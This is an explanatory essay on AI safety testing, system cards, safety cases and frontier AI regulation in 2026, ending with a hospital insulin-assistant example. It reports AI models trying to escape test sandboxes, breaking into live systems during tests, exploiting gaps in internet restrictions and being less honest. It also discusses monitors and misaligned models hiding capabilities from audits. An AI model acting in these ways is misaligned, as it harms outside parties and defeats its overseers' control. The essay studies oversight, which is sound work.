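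Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, with a system card, a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it concluded. Many of the claims in the *System Card* (2026) are comparisons with earlier models. For example, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones. It reasons that the model performed much like Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold for new weapons. Relying on an earlier judgement saves a lot of work, but any mistake in that judgement carries over to the new model.

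Anthropic also reports that it found no sign that the model could develop new kinds of cyberattack, and no safeguard bypass that it would rate as critically severe. These findings are more reassuring the more thoroughly the testers looked.

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The newest evidence comes from an automated audit of Opus 5.5's behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios, in which it scored better than any earlier model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). A few thousand scenarios can't rule out rare failures, so the rating depends much more on the argument in Anthropic's risk report than on the number of tests the model passed.

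The model also tried to get around its limits about 85 percent less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic said that every attempt was minor and that the model reported each one itself. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that the model tried to escape an isolated test environment in 1.5 percent of runs. If both figures come from the same test, the older models tried in about 10 percent of runs. Neither figure measures how often the model would do this in ordinary work, where it may have less reason to try.

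Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single prompts slightly less often than Opus 5 did, and it did worse in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the safeguards that customers' versions have, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Buyers can learn a lot when a developer publishes such results, but Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations can't find every possible failure before release.

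### How far outside testers could check

Anthropic wrote in the card that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development, and that outside testing supported this. METR (2026) had tested the model for 10 business days on five tasks. METR drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. METR stated that it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic complied with any particular threshold, or to assess the model's alignment.

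On November 5, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

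This doesn't prove the card was wrong. If AI caused 60 percent of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.5 times as fast, or 2.1 times at the top of METR's range. METR's figures also include unreleased models, at least one of which Anthropic finished training after the card came out. But the threshold was well within the range of uncertainty, and a reader of the card couldn't have known that from ten days of outside testing.

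Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others accelerate AI development too. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy.

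### Tests that blocked a release

Six days after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on honesty and asking permission. It also sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

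OpenAI therefore gave up a valuable release because of test results alone, without a complete specification of good behaviour. It had the previous model as a clear standard of comparison, and the faults were common enough to show up in tests. The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would catch a rare fault or one that the model hid.

OpenAI hopes to train more models from the same base. If one passes testing, outsiders should ask how many versions failed before it, as they should whenever a developer patches and retests a model.

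### Tests that caused harm

In July 2026, hundreds of unreleased OpenAI agents worked together during a cybersecurity test and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. After those incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In September, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot.

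OpenAI responded to the July incident by pausing some training for two weeks and isolating its test environments more strictly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new monitoring. Automated classifiers check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems, which examine what the agent did. OpenAI aims to alert staff to concerns within 30 minutes. If the agent has likely breached a critical boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

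OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. This protects people outside the company, but it makes the tests less realistic, because many customers will give the finished model internet access. The developer then learns less about how the model behaves with internet access, which is when it is most dangerous.

OpenAI releases models and learns from the problems that follow. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of the company's major launches, resigned over this approach, which he wrote "guarantees periodic failures". Asianet Newsable reports that he wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also argues that current tests can't guarantee safe behaviour after release.

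The incidents are a problem for anyone who relies on testing alone. If a test can harm outsiders, the developer needs good reason to believe it is safe before running it, and that reason can't come from the test itself.

### A worked safety case

On September 28, OpenAI called for requiring developers to write structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, company decision-making, and incident investigations. Zvi's summary includes worst-case stress tests, a written record of staff dissent, approval by senior leaders, and the ability to undo training. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement, but he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident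 even if a safeguard stopped it.

Anthropic's August risk report already contains much of the argument that such a case needs. It says it is "very unlikely" that its models show severe misalignment in most situations without Anthropic having noticed. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how Anthropic trained the models in question, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic rates such misalignment "unlikely" on two of these lines and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Together they support the stronger conclusion of "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent.

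To illustrate the argument with a simplified case and invented numbers, suppose a developer claims that its model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions in its first year of use. This claim depends on three others.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no severe misalignment that the developer missed | Behavioural audits, a review of the training, experience with earlier models | 5% |
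| A misaligned model couldn't do serious damage in secret | Tests of how well the model can hide its reasoning and actions | 20% |
| Monitoring and isolation would stop an attempt | Attacks on these safeguards by experts and other models | 10% |

A catastrophe happens only if all three sub-claims are wrong, and 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

The calculation is weakest where it combines the first two rows, because the 20 percent has to apply to a model that is already misaligned and has fooled the audits. Such a model may well have recognised that it was being tested, so it could also have hidden what it can do. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that such a model could do damage in secret, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards would then fail. The result becomes 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 2 percent, which is 20 times the developer's limit.

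The case also assumes that the developer has thought of every important way the model could cause a catastrophe. If there is a 1 percent chance that it missed one, and missing one would lead to catastrophe one time in ten, the risk of catastrophe rises by another 1 in 1,000. Anthropic states this assumption as a separate claim that its analysis of threats is sufficient.

A verified run-time monitor that limits the model's connections could strengthen the third row, even if the model had deceptively passed every test. It would do little for the first row, because nobody has a formal definition of misalignment on which to base a proof.

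Outsiders have started to check sub-claims like these. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine four claims: that training didn't reward the model for working against its developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

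OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Three former OpenAI safety researchers object that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things and falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

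### Could safety cases just lend approval?

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Alek Westover (2026) argues against using safety cases to control the pace of AI development for now. Under the rule he considers, a developer must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it can't. His main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to approve, so he expects them to approve dangerous models.

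He also thinks the rule would take effect too late, because thieves could steal the methods for building a dangerous model before anyone tried to deploy it. A company that plans to stop just short of danger may also be less able to stop than it thought.

The usual argument for safety cases starts from the modest premise, stated in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. A developer that can't explain this hasn't earned approval. If nobody can make a compelling case that a dangerous model is safe, a strict auditor would block it, which is what Westover wants. Without a written case, someone still has to decide whether to release the model, but outsiders can't see or dispute the reasoning.

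Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, share some of Westover's low opinion of existing AI safety cases, but they want developers to do them properly rather than give them up.

These replies answer the claim that the method is useless well, but they are weaker against Westover's prediction that the auditors applying it will give in. The record so far is mixed. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low" and published METR's independent review alongside their own argument. When later events counted against that rating, Anthropic publicly changed it. But the company kept releasing models, and no outside auditor had the power to stop it.

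Westover supports risk assessment and wants a proper science of it, but he would slow development without waiting for that science. His proposals include making companies wait six months before using a new model for AI research and limiting the computing power they use for such research. Inspectors could check compliance with these rules more easily than judge a safety case, but the rules would restrict safe and dangerous models equally.

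His main objection also applies much less to limited uses. The hospital can make a reasonable case for an assistant with a proven cap and a nurse who checks each dose, because it doesn't have to show that the underlying model is harmless in general.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, none of the main laws on frontier AI requires a formal proof. They differ in how much they require developers to test, explain and publish.

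| Law | Tests | Documented argument | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Required, including attempts to provoke failures | Yes, for developers who follow the code | Mostly to the regulator |
| California's SB 53 | Chosen by the developer | Not required | To the public, with incident reports to the state |
| Illinois's audit law | Chosen by the developer | Not required | Similar to California's, with an outside audit |
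| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Chosen by the developer | Not required | Similar to California's |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. A developer who follows it sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. This is close to a safety case, but the developer doesn't have to wait for the office to agree. The UN rules on driverless cars are stricter in this respect, since a manufacturer needs the authorities to accept its safety case.

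California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. The developer largely decides what to test and what result is good enough. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach as a first step. It argues that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules and that waiting could be dangerous, so the law makes companies produce evidence that can inform later rules.

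Illinois and New York have adopted similar rules. New York will also require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The value of Illinois's audits will depend on what the auditors examine, because confirming only that a company followed its own framework doesn't show that the framework is strict enough.

Companies can meet several of these laws with one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, addresses both California's law and the EU code. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, where the concern is that they might evade oversight. Covering internal models matters because the worst incidents of 2026 involved models under test.

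### Proposals for a common standard

A shared standards body could make some of these choices instead of individual developers. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form one by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would change the present system much more if it tested models itself before release and could fail them than if it only published advice. A body that did this testing would need to be independent of its founders, because it would be judging their products.

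OpenAI wants international standards too. In September 2026 it called for shared definitions of good evidence and minimum requirements for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They aren't asking for a mathematical proof. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

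InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds in its superintelligence proposal partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

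### What a business must establish for itself

If the hospital is considering building its insulin assistant on Claude Opus 5.5, it can learn from the system card which dangers Anthropic tested for, which outside groups took part and where the model got worse. This helps it rule out a clearly unsuitable model and choose what to test further. But the card doesn't contain a failure rate for insulin doses, because Anthropic doesn't know the hospital's patients, instructions or staff.

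The hospital also has to check which system it is getting. Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a security team may not be using the model described in the card. Safeguards against biological weapons can also block legitimate research, and a hospital laboratory might have to apply for an exemption. The hospital should therefore test the complete service it will use, with the safeguards switched on.

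The hospital has to decide for itself how many bad doses it can accept, then test whether the assistant stays within that limit when used with the hospital's own charts and nurses. If the assistant can act through other software, the hospital should also decide what the assistant may access and enforce those limits with a program outside the model. The 1.5 percent rate of escape attempts in the developer's tests is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone.

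The hospital's contract should cover what only the developer can provide. This could include notice before the model changes, time for the hospital to repeat its tests, and prompt reports of serious incidents elsewhere. The hospital also needs a way to manage patients' insulin without the assistant, because a developer that discovers a dangerous fault may withdraw the model the same day.
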